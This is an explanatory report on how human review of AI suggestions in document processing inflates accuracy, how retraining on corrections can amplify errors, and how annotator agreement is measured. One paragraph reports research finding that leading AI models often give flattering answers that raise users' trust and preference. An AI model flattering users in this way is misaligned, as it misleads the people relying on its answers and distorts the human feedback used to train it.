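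Undercorrection inflates a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 fields and gets 800 right. Reviewers fix half of the 200 errors, as the Swedish rule of thumb predicts, and leave all the correct values alone. If their output becomes the gold standard, the model matches it on the 800 correct fields and on the 100 errors the reviewers accepted. Its measured accuracy is 90%, although its true accuracy is 80%.

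This also makes it hard to choose a better model. A perfect model would match the 800 fields that were right from the start and the 100 that reviewers fixed, but the test would count it as wrong on the 100 accepted errors, so it would score 90% too. The company would see no reason to switch, and the accepted errors could go into the training data for the current model's next version.

Using a different model for the suggestions doesn't fully solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the gold standard, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. The two models evidently shared some tendencies, so a test set built with one of them is likely to inflate the other's score.

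Suggestions raise agreement between annotators for much the same reason. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), people who judged translations in which a model had already marked the likely errors agreed with each other much more than people who started from unmarked text. The paper attributes the increase in one of its scores to the shared marks. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot of grammatical labelling, in which errors were more systematic with pre-annotation and more random without it. A suggestion can therefore reduce label noise while adding label bias.

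### Expertise and the size of the effect

Schroeder and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers are unusually easy to influence, but two small studies of people with relevant expertise give little reason to hope that specialists are harder to influence.

In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's topics already marked. Their average chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4 was 0.44 alone and 0.72 with its suggestions. They also read more than twice as fast with suggestions. Agreement was higher with suggestions for all four transcripts, but the gap ranged from 9 to 48 percentage points. Choi and colleagues report that the overall difference was extremely unlikely to be due to chance, but their test treats 176 paragraphs as independent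 even though only four people labelled them. With so few people, the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

The same research group then ran a similar study with six analysts and school improvement plans written by principals. The analysts' agreement with the model was 55% when they worked alone and 73% when they saw its topics (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025, *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*).

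Before assigning topics, the analysts had to decide which topics the plans contained, and the model's suggestions may have narrowed what they looked for. The pair working alone listed 15 topics, while the two pairs who had first seen the model's list of eight listed 8 and 11. Pairs of people differ for many reasons, so these counts prove little by themselves. After discussion, all six analysts agreed on 13 topics, five of which the model had missed, including attendance. The policy experts also found a topic missing from their list and insisted on adding "Policing and Surveillance".

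Suggestions can also introduce a bias that reviewers would not otherwise show. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people showed little bias without recommendations, but followed severely biased ones about 90% of the time. If an employer stored these decisions as training labels, the data would appear to record human recruiters' judgement.

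A model's suggestion seems to sway reviewers most when they have no firm basis for disagreeing. Most people caught a misread digit in an emissions table because they could compare it with the page. They have no such check when deciding whether a paragraph is about "community resilience" or which of two good applicants deserves an interview. Most invoice fields can be checked in much the same way as the emissions figures, but an email's relevance to a lawsuit is more a matter of judgment.

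### What reduces the pull of a suggestion

Warnings are easy to add, but they had little effect. In a third condition, Akter and colleagues told the analysts that AI suggestions can anchor people's judgement and to be sceptical of them. Agreement with the model was 71%, compared with 73% without the warning. The analysts also worked faster after the warning, but this may have been due to practice, because they did those plans last. Labelling the suggestions as AI-generated also made little difference in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, where agreement stayed above 80% with or without the label.

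Planted errors had a more visible effect. The translation study occasionally showed people obviously wrong suggestions to check that they were paying attention. They accepted 84% of the model's marks in the document just before such a check and 73% in the document just after it. An error can only reduce people's trust if they notice it, which may explain why three early errors made no difference to people checking emissions figures. The drop in acceptance may not last, and if most of the marks were right, some of the extra rejections were probably wrong. A team that plants errors should track how many correct suggestions its reviewers change as well as how many wrong ones they accept.

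Beck and colleagues propose dividing the work so that one group decides whether each suggestion is correct and another enters the new values. Rejecting a suggestion would then take no more effort than accepting it. They didn't test this, but judging by their results, reviewers would probably reject more correct suggestions as well as more incorrect ones. Removing a button that confirms a whole page at once would also reduce the difference in effort, but by making acceptance slower.

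Telling checkers that someone will review their work may help more. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, had several people recode a sample of American death certificates, each with different access to the earlier codes:

| Who recoded the certificates | What they saw | Estimated error rate of the original coders |
|---|---|---|
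| Expert | Nothing | 4.27% |
| Experienced checker | The original code | 3.67% |
| Expert | The original code and a second coder's | 3.05% |

Harris and French consider the first figure the best estimate, after an adjustment for the expert's own mistakes. The experienced checkers came much closer to it than expected from the rule of thumb. They knew that others would review their work, whereas checkers in earlier years knew that hardly anyone would review theirs. Every code they changed also counted as an error in the study, while earlier checkers could change a debatable code without blaming the original coder, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing about the review. Harris and French doubted that an office could create these conditions every day without losing the savings that make dependent review attractive.

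The last row of the table suggests a risk in the common practice of having an expert decide between two people's labels. These experts were the best coders available, yet they reported fewer errors than the less skilled checkers did. This may be partly because some certificates were ambiguous, and an expert has no reason to call a defensible code wrong. But experts may also be less likely to look for a third code when they see two matching wrong ones.

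The surest way to keep a suggestion from influencing someone's judgement is to hide it until they have decided. Census offices developed an economical version of this for the 1970 censuses in the United States and Sweden. Two coders worked without seeing each other's codes, and a third coded the answer only if they disagreed. Two coders can still make the same mistake. On the death certificates where two coders agreed and a third didn't, Harris and French's independent expert sided with the majority only about 80% of the time.

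In document AI, the model can take the place of one coder. The reviewer enters a value from the scan, the software compares it with the model's, and the reviewer then sees the suggestion and decides whether to change the entry. If the software stores both the first and the final answer, the organisation can see how often reviewers corrected a mistake after seeing the suggestion and how often they abandoned a correct value. The experiments with AI suggestions described here always showed the suggestion first, so they don't measure how well people resist it after committing to an answer. Even if reviewers often give in, the first answer remains available as an independent label.

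The drawback of hiding suggestions is that reviewers have to type every value themselves and lose most of the time the model was supposed to save. A reasonable compromise is to hide the suggestions for all documents in the test set and for a small random sample of the daily work. The suggestions then don't bias the test scores, and the sample shows roughly how many errors reviewers are accepting in the rest of the work.

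Independent review can catch only errors that the reviewer and the model don't share. It would not catch the misread British dates, for example, if the model had learned from the same reviewers' labels.

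## How corrections return to training, and when they amplify an error

If reviewers accept the misread British dates, the dates can become training data for the next model, which will make the same mistake on new invoices. Other errors shrink each time the model retrains. An error grows when reviewers add examples of it to the training data faster than they remove them, and that depends partly on which outputs they see.

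### Corrected fields and relevance decisions

If a reviewer leaves a parent company's name in the vendor field, the name can return to training as a confirmed label, whether the reviewer checked it or clicked past it. After retraining, the model is more likely to enter the parent company's name on similar invoices. It will probably also be more confident, so fewer of those invoices will fall below the confidence threshold and go to a reviewer.

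In technology-assisted review, decisions return to training much faster, because the model can retrain after every batch. If a reviewer wrongly accepts routine newsletters, the model will send more of them, and the reviewer will have many chances to notice the mistake. But if a reviewer in a bribery case wrongly rejects expense claims, the model will rank the rest lower, and the search may end before anyone reads the claims that could reveal the mistake.

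Wrong acceptances stay visible, but reviewers may still not correct them. The Irish barrister J went on accepting documents long after three colleagues had stopped. The model kept sending J documents it had chosen partly because of those acceptances, though the study doesn't show that this loop caused the drift.

### How preferences create a house style

To train a model to write better summaries and answers, developers often show people two versions and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each text *y* a score *r(y)*. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers version A to version B depends on the difference between their scores:

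$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The developer then trains the language model to produce texts with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. (A newer method, direct preference optimisation, does without a separate reward model but aims for the same balance.) In theory, the best balance is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

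where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of the text, $\pi(y)$ the new one, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty.

The reward model learns which version people chose, but not why they chose it. If reviewers prefer accurate summaries of contracts, and those summaries also tend to open with a firm conclusion, the reward model can score firm openings higher too. The language model may then open with a firm conclusion even when the contract is ambiguous.

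In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for such a style in Meta's open model Llama 3.2. They had two versions of the model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Base version had learned only to predict text, while Meta had trained the Instruct version further, partly on preferences. Instruct used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base. It used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and all but one of them were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts.

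Meta had made other changes to Instruct, so this comparison can't show that preferences caused the difference. Juzek and Ward therefore asked 400 people to choose between abstracts in pairs of similar length and content, one with many of the words Instruct uses especially often and one with few. Most participants were in Africa, because AI companies often hire workers in poorer countries for this task. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 choices, participants picked the version with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

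They call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats the choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts. It also gives 52.4%, but the reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 50%, or no preference. The significance test reported with this analysis doesn't rule that out, because it compares the figure with zero instead of 50%. When the version with more of the overused words contained "nuanced", people tended to choose the other version. The evidence that human preferences caused Instruct's word overuse is therefore weak, although the overuse itself is well established.

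If a preference of 52.4% is real, it could have a large effect even though no individual reviewer would have noticed having it. It corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.1. If the original model was equally likely to write either version, the trained model would write the preferred one 72% of the time with the penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, a fairly common setting, and 99% of the time with a much weaker penalty of 0.02. Real training doesn't reach this theoretical optimum exactly, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

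Reviewers may also reward agreement. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering answers were common across leading AI models and increased users' trust and preference for them, according to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. Their study concerned personal conflicts, but in document work a manager might similarly prefer the summary that supports a decision already made. Asking reviewers whether each summary is correct before asking which one reads better would at least separate the two judgements.

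### A simple model of the loop

Fields and categories are easier to analyse than preferences because they have right answers. Suppose a company's vendor field sometimes contains the parent company, and let:

- *b* be the share of training labels that follow this wrong convention
- *e* be the share of the model's wrong outputs that reviewers see
- *c* be the share of its correct outputs that reviewers see
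- *u* be the undercorrection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept when they see them
- *o* be the share of correct outputs that reviewers change to the wrong convention when they see them.

Assume that the model reproduces its labels, so a share *b* of its outputs is wrong, and that all its outputs become labels for the next model, whether or not anyone reviewed them. Reviewers correct $e(1-u)b$ of the outputs and spoil $c\,o(1-b)$, so the next share of wrong labels is

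$$b' = b - e(1-u)b + c\,o(1-b)$$

The share stops changing when the corrections equal the new errors:

$$b^* = \frac{c\,o}{e(1-u)+c\,o}$$

An error below $b^*$ grows towards it, and an error above $b^*$ shrinks towards it.

This example uses 0.69 for *u*, because people checking emissions figures caught only 31% of the values that did not meet the definitions. Nobody measured *o* for this kind of error, so 0.05 is a guess. If reviewers see all the outputs, $b^*$ is about 14%. Suppose 40 of 1,000 vendor names are wrong. Reviewers correct 12 of them and accept 28, but they also change 48 of the 960 correct names to the parent company, so the next model trains on 76 wrong names instead of 40.

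In this example, 48 of the 60 changes made the data worse. A team that trained only on the changed values, which is easy to do with a filter for corrected fields, would mostly teach the next model the wrong convention.

The table follows the loop through several rounds. In its last column, reviewers see only 5% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones, as could happen if the model is confident about its wrong answers:

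| Rounds of retraining | Everything reviewed, starting at 4% | Everything reviewed, starting at 30% | Confident errors escape review, starting at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 24.2% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 20.5% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Eventual level | 14% | 14% | 39% |

When *e* equals *c*, they cancel out of the formula for $b^*$. Reviewing twice as many randomly chosen documents would bring the company to 14% sooner but wouldn't change that level. Halving either *u* or *o* would roughly halve it. A clear rule about parent companies could reduce both, which makes it a better investment than more reviewers.

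The outcome depends heavily on the type of error. People caught 82% of misspelt values in the emissions experiment, and a reviewer has no reason to change a correct digit to the wrong one the model tends to produce. With *u* at 0.18 and *o* at 0.001, correction and retraining nearly eliminate the error, which settles at about 0.1%.

The electricity bill is the opposite extreme, because the corrections themselves add errors. When a model correctly gives the current charges, staff who have always recorded the amount due will change the answer to that. If they change 90% of the right answers and correct only 5% of the wrong ones, the error rate settles at about 95% over repeated retraining, even if the first model made no errors.

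### Errors that never reach a reviewer

With so little review, the error takes about 27 rounds to rise halfway from 4% to the eventual 39% in the table, and a company would probably change its software or suppliers before then. The result also depends on unreviewed outputs becoming labels, which not all companies allow.

Rossum trains only on documents that someone has checked. If the company in the last column kept only the outputs its reviewers had seen, the share of wrong labels would settle at about 6%. This supports Rossum's policy less strongly than it seems to, because the 6% measures errors in the labels. It applies to the model's output only if the model performs as well on the documents nobody checked. Reviewers never saw those documents because the model's confidence was above the threshold, and the training data may contain few invoices of the kind on which the model confuses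 parent and vendor.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe the same difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A judge must grant bail before a court can learn whether a defendant will return for trial. Testing a model only on defendants whom judges chose to release can therefore misstate how well it would predict the behaviour of the others.

Reviewing a random sample of high-confidence documents would reveal errors that the threshold hides, because an unreviewed invoice is still on file and someone can read it. Courts can't check bail decisions this way, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done on bail. Document AI has the same problem when the label depends on what happens after a decision. For example, rereading a rejected applicant's CV can't show an employer how well that person would have done the job.

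*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using cases that experts decide consistently to make up for some of the missing outcomes. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right. If everyone in an office follows the wrong convention, such as recording the amount due, their consistency would only confirm the error.

Even a small share of independent labels can have a large effect. If 5% of each new training set comes from people who see no suggestions and follow the right rule, and the rest comes from the loop in the last column, the error settles at about 13% instead of 39%. With 20% independent labels, it settles below 4%. But if the independent annotators share the wrong convention, their labels will raise the error instead.

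### When a model exaggerates its labels

A model's rate of error often differs from the rate in its labels, as Taori and Hashimoto (2022) explain in *Data Feedback Loops*. For example, some photographs of healthcare workers could show either nurses or doctors, with nothing in the picture to settle it. If two-thirds of these photographs are labelled "nurse", a model that always gives the most probable answer will label them all "nurse", while a model that draws its answers at random in proportion to the labels will keep the share at two-thirds.

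Taori and Hashimoto simulate a system that adds *m* human labels and *k* model labels to its training data in each round. Let $\delta$ be the largest amount by which training shifts the bias of the model's answers away from the bias of its labels. If $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset does, the total amplification, however many rounds follow, is at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If people supply half of the new labels, the limit is twice $\delta$. If they supply a fifth, it is five times $\delta$.

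In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When it supplied half of the new labels, the share rose by 0.3 points. The models also became more accurate overall because the dataset had grown tenfold.

Photographs of activities such as cooking produced a very different result. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities in which 60 to 80% of the people were labelled "female". The average was about 70%, but the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, it did so 97% of the time when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. The formula was of little use for predicting how far the bias would go, because even doubling the 20-point shift allows a share above 100%. In a third experiment, with generated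 text, one measure of repetition exceeded the limit they had estimated from the first model.

Systems that draw answers at random were more stable in the text experiment, but a company can't pick the vendor's name on an invoice at random. It can only reduce the uncertainty, for example by giving the model the purchase order, or send uncertain cases to someone who knows the answer.

Applying the formula also requires deciding whether a suggestion that a reviewer accepted counts as a human label or a model label. In the simulations, people labelled their share without any influence from the model. Suppose a company adds 5,000 reviewed documents in each round, but reviewers labelled only 250 of them without seeing a suggestion. The multiplier is 1 if all 5,000 count as human labels and 20 if only the 250 do. The realistic multiplier is probably closer to 1 for misread digits, which reviewers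 usually catch, and much higher for values with the wrong meaning. Rossum's human check therefore reduces the feedback effect but doesn't eliminate it.

### How noise can make bias worse

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports that a neural network amplified a small bias in the human answers it was trained on. Fifty people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

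To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on two artificial sets of labels, each with 53% "more sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network also output "more sad" 53% of the time. When the labels were random apart from that 53% share, it output "more sad" every time, because the faces no longer helped predict the label and the more common label was always the best guess.

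Label noise tends to cancel out in label counts, but it can make a model's bias worse. If clerks enter the parent company on 53% of a set of very similar invoices, with no pattern the model can learn, the model may enter it on all of them, whereas at 47% it may never enter it. Retraining can therefore remove a wrong convention that a minority of clerks follow, but spread one that a narrow majority follow.

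### What reviewers learn from a biased model

Glickman and Sharot then tested whether the network changed people's own judgement. Another 50 people judged 150 sets of faces on their own and 300 more with the network. For each of the 300, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. They changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed, compared with 11% in a similar group that saw other people's answers instead.

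Their first answers also moved towards the network's bias. Apart from an initial practice effect, people working alone had not leaned towards "more sad". Participants working with the network gave that answer 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers showed no significant increase. The bias also grew when participants saw the network's answers labelled as human, or human answers labelled as AI, so both the biased answers and the belief that answers came from an AI seemed to matter.

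This is a problem for having reviewers enter a value before they see the model's suggestion. Their first entry is still influenced by what they have learned from thousands of earlier suggestions. In the simple loop, such learning would raise both *u* and *o*. If *u* rose from 0.69 to 0.8 and *o* from 0.05 to 0.1, the eventual error would rise from 14% to 33%. It would be safer to have people who don't normally work with the model label its test set.

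The same process can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. After they worked with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, their estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although Glickman and Sharot found the two effects were about equally large.

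Participants who saw 12 faces for half a second had little to rely on, while an invoice reviewer can look at the page again. The effect is probably much smaller for reading a printed date than for judging relevance or tone. Glickman and Sharot also did not retrain the face network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so they did not complete the loop.

### Evidence from working document systems

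The evidence for a complete feedback loop comes mainly from simulations, while studies of documents support its separate steps. These studies show that models learn filing errors from their labels and that reviewers accept wrong values. Amplification is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't show how large it is in any particular company.

The Irish lawsuit comes closest to a complete loop in real work, because the model kept retraining on the barristers' decisions. No comparable group reviewed the same documents in an order unaffected by their decisions, so the drift in the barristers' standards could have come from the loop, from fatigue, or from what they had already read.

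The opioid case is weak evidence of improvement, since a model trained on the reviewers' decisions matched the expert slightly more closely than the reviewers had. But that comparison covers only one round of training, and no later reviewers worked from the model's output.

Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers took this risk seriously enough to begin adding a hidden mark to the output of their translation system. The researchers worried that the system would train on its own translations from the web. Their precaution doesn't show that such translations had already damaged a model.

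A company could measure the effect directly by labelling the same documents twice, once by ordinary review and once without the model's suggestions. It would then train one copy of the model on each set of labels and test both copies against labels from people who had seen neither set. If the copy trained on ordinary review repeated more of the old model's errors, the difference would show how many errors the loop had added.

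### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates feedback loops only in systems that it classifies as high-risk and that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future input, and take measures against any loops that remain.

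This clearly describes a system that learns from each correction as it arrives. It is less clear whether it covers a product that stays fixed until someone selects documents and trains a new version, although the same error can return that way. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as a cause of distribution shift, a change in the data that a model receives. A company that checked only its incoming documents for changes would miss many labelling loops, because the documents can stay the same while the labels get worse.

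The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A warning of this kind made little difference to the analysts who labelled school improvement plans. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the problem. The experiments with suggestions support this, since how a screen displays a suggestion and how much effort it takes to reject it are both design choices.

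Most invoice processing falls outside these rules. *High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight sensitive areas from the Act's Annex III, including employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Accounts payable is not among them. Document review by a law firm probably falls outside the rules too, because the entry on justice mainly covers systems that assist courts.

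A system used in a sensitive area may be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* gives the examples of turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting incoming documents into categories, which describe much of document AI. But a system in a sensitive area that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the Act's text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons before selling the system.

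The same CV software can therefore be high-risk or not, depending on how it is used. Copying applicants' qualifications into a database may be a narrow task, but ranking the applicants is not. In a European Commission example, a system that ranks candidates for a shortlist is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it. For public services, the Commission treats software that assesses whether someone is eligible for a health screening as high-risk, but not software that only identifies people who need preventive care, provided that nobody uses its output to control access.

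As of December 2026, the European Union's rules on feedback loops and automation bias do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether the rules apply to a private employer's older CV-ranking system may therefore depend on whether retraining it on recruiters' corrections counts as a significant design change.

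## Measuring agreement between annotators

Before a company retrains a model on its reviewers' corrections, it can check how consistent the reviewers are by giving several of them the same documents and comparing their labels. Several formulas summarise this comparison as a single number, and the same labels can get an excellent score with one formula and a mediocre score with another.

### From percent agreement to alpha

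The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of documents to which two annotators gave the same label. It can be high even if the annotators read nothing. If two reviewers each mark a random 10% of emails as relevant, their labels will match on about 82% of all the emails.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if both annotators had used each label as often as they did, but at random. Suppose two annotators judge the relevance of 100 documents and agree on 90 of them:

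| | Relevant documents common | Relevant documents rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

If two annotators each mark 50 of 100 documents as relevant, their expected chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. If relevant documents are rarer and each annotator marks only 10, chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Observed agreement of 90% is therefore 40 percentage points above chance in the first case but only 8 in the second.

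Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. For each document *i*, it calculates the share of pairs of annotators who agree:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

where *n* is the number of annotators and $n_{ij}$ the number who chose label *j*. If two people call a page a letter and a third calls it a memo, one of the three pairs agrees and the document scores one third. The average over all documents is $P_o$, and $P_e$ comes from how often the whole group used each label.

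Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The user chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. With unordered categories, every mismatch usually counts as 1. On a relevance scale from 1 to 4 with squared differences, a disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as 1, and one between 1 and 4 counts as 9. Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing, because it uses whatever pairs of labels exist.

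James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, sets out which designs each one suits:

| Who labelled what | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two annotators, ordered scale | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement |
| Three or more annotators, the same number of labels for each document | Fleiss's kappa |
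| Any number of annotators, with labels missing or an ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Any number of annotators, continuous scores | Intraclass correlation, the share of variation due to real differences between items |

James treats alpha and Cohen's kappa as equivalent for two annotators with unordered categories and no missing labels, but the two measures differ if one annotator is stricter. Suppose one reviewer marks 30 of 100 emails as relevant and a colleague marks only 10 of those 30. Cohen's kappa is 0.41, because it uses each person's own rate to estimate chance agreement. Alpha is 0.38, because it pools their rates. The gap is small, but alpha is the better choice if the company wants to detect differences in strictness.

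### The dispute over rare labels

Many researchers regard the fall from 0.80 to 0.44 as a defect, which they call the kappa paradox. The best-known alternative is Gwet's AC1, which keeps kappa's formula but changes the chance term. With two categories, if a share *p* of all the labels are "yes", it is

$$P_e = 2p(1-p)$$

In the example, AC1 is 0.80 when relevant documents are common and 0.88 when they are rare. PABAK, another alternative, fixes chance agreement at 50% and gives 0.80 in both cases.

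*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises the main arguments about kappa. Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every label as random, although annotators presumably read most documents properly. Kraemer and others accept the lower scores, arguing that it is hard to be reliable when nearly all the items are alike.

AC1 has a serious weakness too, because it can be well above 0 even when annotators answer at random. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) simulated annotators whose yes or no answers ignored the items. When these annotators randomly said yes 20% or 80% of the time, AC1 averaged about 0.53, while a version of kappa stayed close to 0. Menzner and Leidner don't consider this a failure, since AC1 uses a different baseline, but someone who reads 0 as "no better than guessing" will be misled by AC1's scores.

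Kappa's critics are right that it can fall when annotators are just as careful as before, but the labels can also become less useful when this happens. Suppose each annotator gets a random 10% of labels wrong. Kappa will be about 0.64 if half the documents are relevant and about 0.25 if only 5% are. The share of documents marked relevant that really are relevant also falls, from 90% to 32%. A lawyer looking for relevant emails should want a measure that reflects this drop.

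The best choice therefore depends on whether agreement on "no" matters for the task. In the example with rare relevant documents, both annotators said yes to only 5 of the 15 documents that at least one of them said yes to, which is poor agreement if the aim is to find relevant emails. Menzner and Leidner give the contrasting example of engineers who check an aircraft against a list of possible defects. Most boxes should stay empty, and agreeing that they are empty is a large part of the job.

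Some samples have ratings too concentrated at one end of the scale for any coefficient to show how well annotators agree across all of it. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning, two annotators rated the output for 28 legal issues, and one rating accounted for most of the scores. Kappa was unstable, so the paper treats AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, as the more faithful figure. The high agreement on good output is real, but there were too few low ratings to show whether the annotators would agree on bad output.

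### Spans, boxes, links and several labels at once

These formulas assume that everyone has labelled the same list of items. In extraction, each annotator also decides what the items are.

When two annotators mark passages in a text, nobody can count the passages both left unmarked, because a page contains too many possible ones. Researchers therefore usually treat one annotator's markings as the answers and the other's as predictions, and calculate an F-score. If one marks 10 passages, the other marks 8, and 6 are identical, the F-score is 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or 0.67. The score is the same whichever annotator supplies the answers, but it doesn't correct for chance agreement.

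An exact-match F-score gives no credit when two annotators mark the same address but one leaves out its last line. Measures that allow partial overlap can separate disagreement about labels from disagreement about boundaries. In *Argument Mining Driven Analysis of Peer-Reviews* (2020), annotators marked arguments in reviews of scientific papers. Alpha was 0.86 for the labels on overlapping passages but 0.57 when the length of the overlap also counted, so reporting only the first figure would leave out most of the disagreement.

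The standard measure of overlap between two boxes on a page is intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If one annotator boxes a three-line address and another leaves off the last line, the overlap is about 0.67. The boxes count as a match if the required overlap is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, propose a way to use alpha for boxes:

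1. Match boxes from different annotators that overlap enough, with a preference for boxes that have the same label.
2. Make a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each matched object.
3. Enter "no object" wherever an annotator assigned to the page drew no box, so that an overlooked field counts as disagreement.
4. Calculate alpha from the table.

The overlap required for two annotators' boxes to count as a match can be set by comparing boxes on the same page with boxes on different pages, which can match only by chance. This matters for business documents, where chance overlap is probably common because logos and totals often appear in similar positions on unrelated invoices.

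Agreement on links between fields is even harder to measure, because two annotators can agree on a link between a question and its answer only if they agree on both boxes. If they match on 90% of the boxes, and the mismatches are independent, both ends will match for only 81% of the links. It is therefore better to report agreement on boxes first, and then agreement on links among the boxes that match. In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) identify choosing a distance function and interpreting the result as main obstacles to using alpha for such complex labels.

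If a document can have several labels, the result depends heavily on how many were available. Menzner and Leidner give a small example in which three annotators labelled four news sentences with any of 31 types of bias. Nobody used 20 of the types:

| | All 31 types | The 11 types someone used |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 91% | 76% |
| Kappa with pooled rates | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
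| PABAK | 0.83 | 0.52 |

A company could raise three of these four figures by adding irrelevant categories to its list. Measures based only on the labels that people chose avoid this. For example, the Jaccard index divides the number of labels both annotators chose by the number at least one of them chose.

### How well people agree on page layout

DocLayNet, a dataset of 80,863 pages from reports, manuals, patents and similar documents, provides some of the most detailed figures on annotator agreement in document work. Pfitzmann, Auer and colleagues (2022) had annotators draw boxes around and label 11 kinds of page element. They gave 1,591 pages to three annotators each, and the annotators could not see each other's work.

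The score is mean average precision, which treats one person's boxes as correct and measures how well another's match them. It averages the results for ten required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, so the address box with an overlap of 0.67 would match at only four of the ten. The ranges cover different pairs of annotators, and 100 is perfect:

| Element | All documents | Scientific articles | Financial reports |
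|---|---|---|---|
| Page footer | 93–94 | 100 | 88–90 |
| List item | 87–88 | 97 | 74–83 |
| Page header | 85–89 | 98–100 | 66–76 |
| Caption | 84–89 | 94–99 | 40–61 |
| Text | 84–86 | 89–93 | 81–86 |
| Footnote | 83–91 | 62–88 | no figure |
| Formula | 83–85 | 84–87 | no figure |
| Section header | 83–84 | 94–95 | 76–81 |
| Table | 77–81 | 98–99 | 75–80 |
| Picture | 69–71 | 69–82 | 56–59 |
| Title | 60–72 | 94–100 | 24–63 |
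| All elements | 82–83 | 89–94 | 71–74 |

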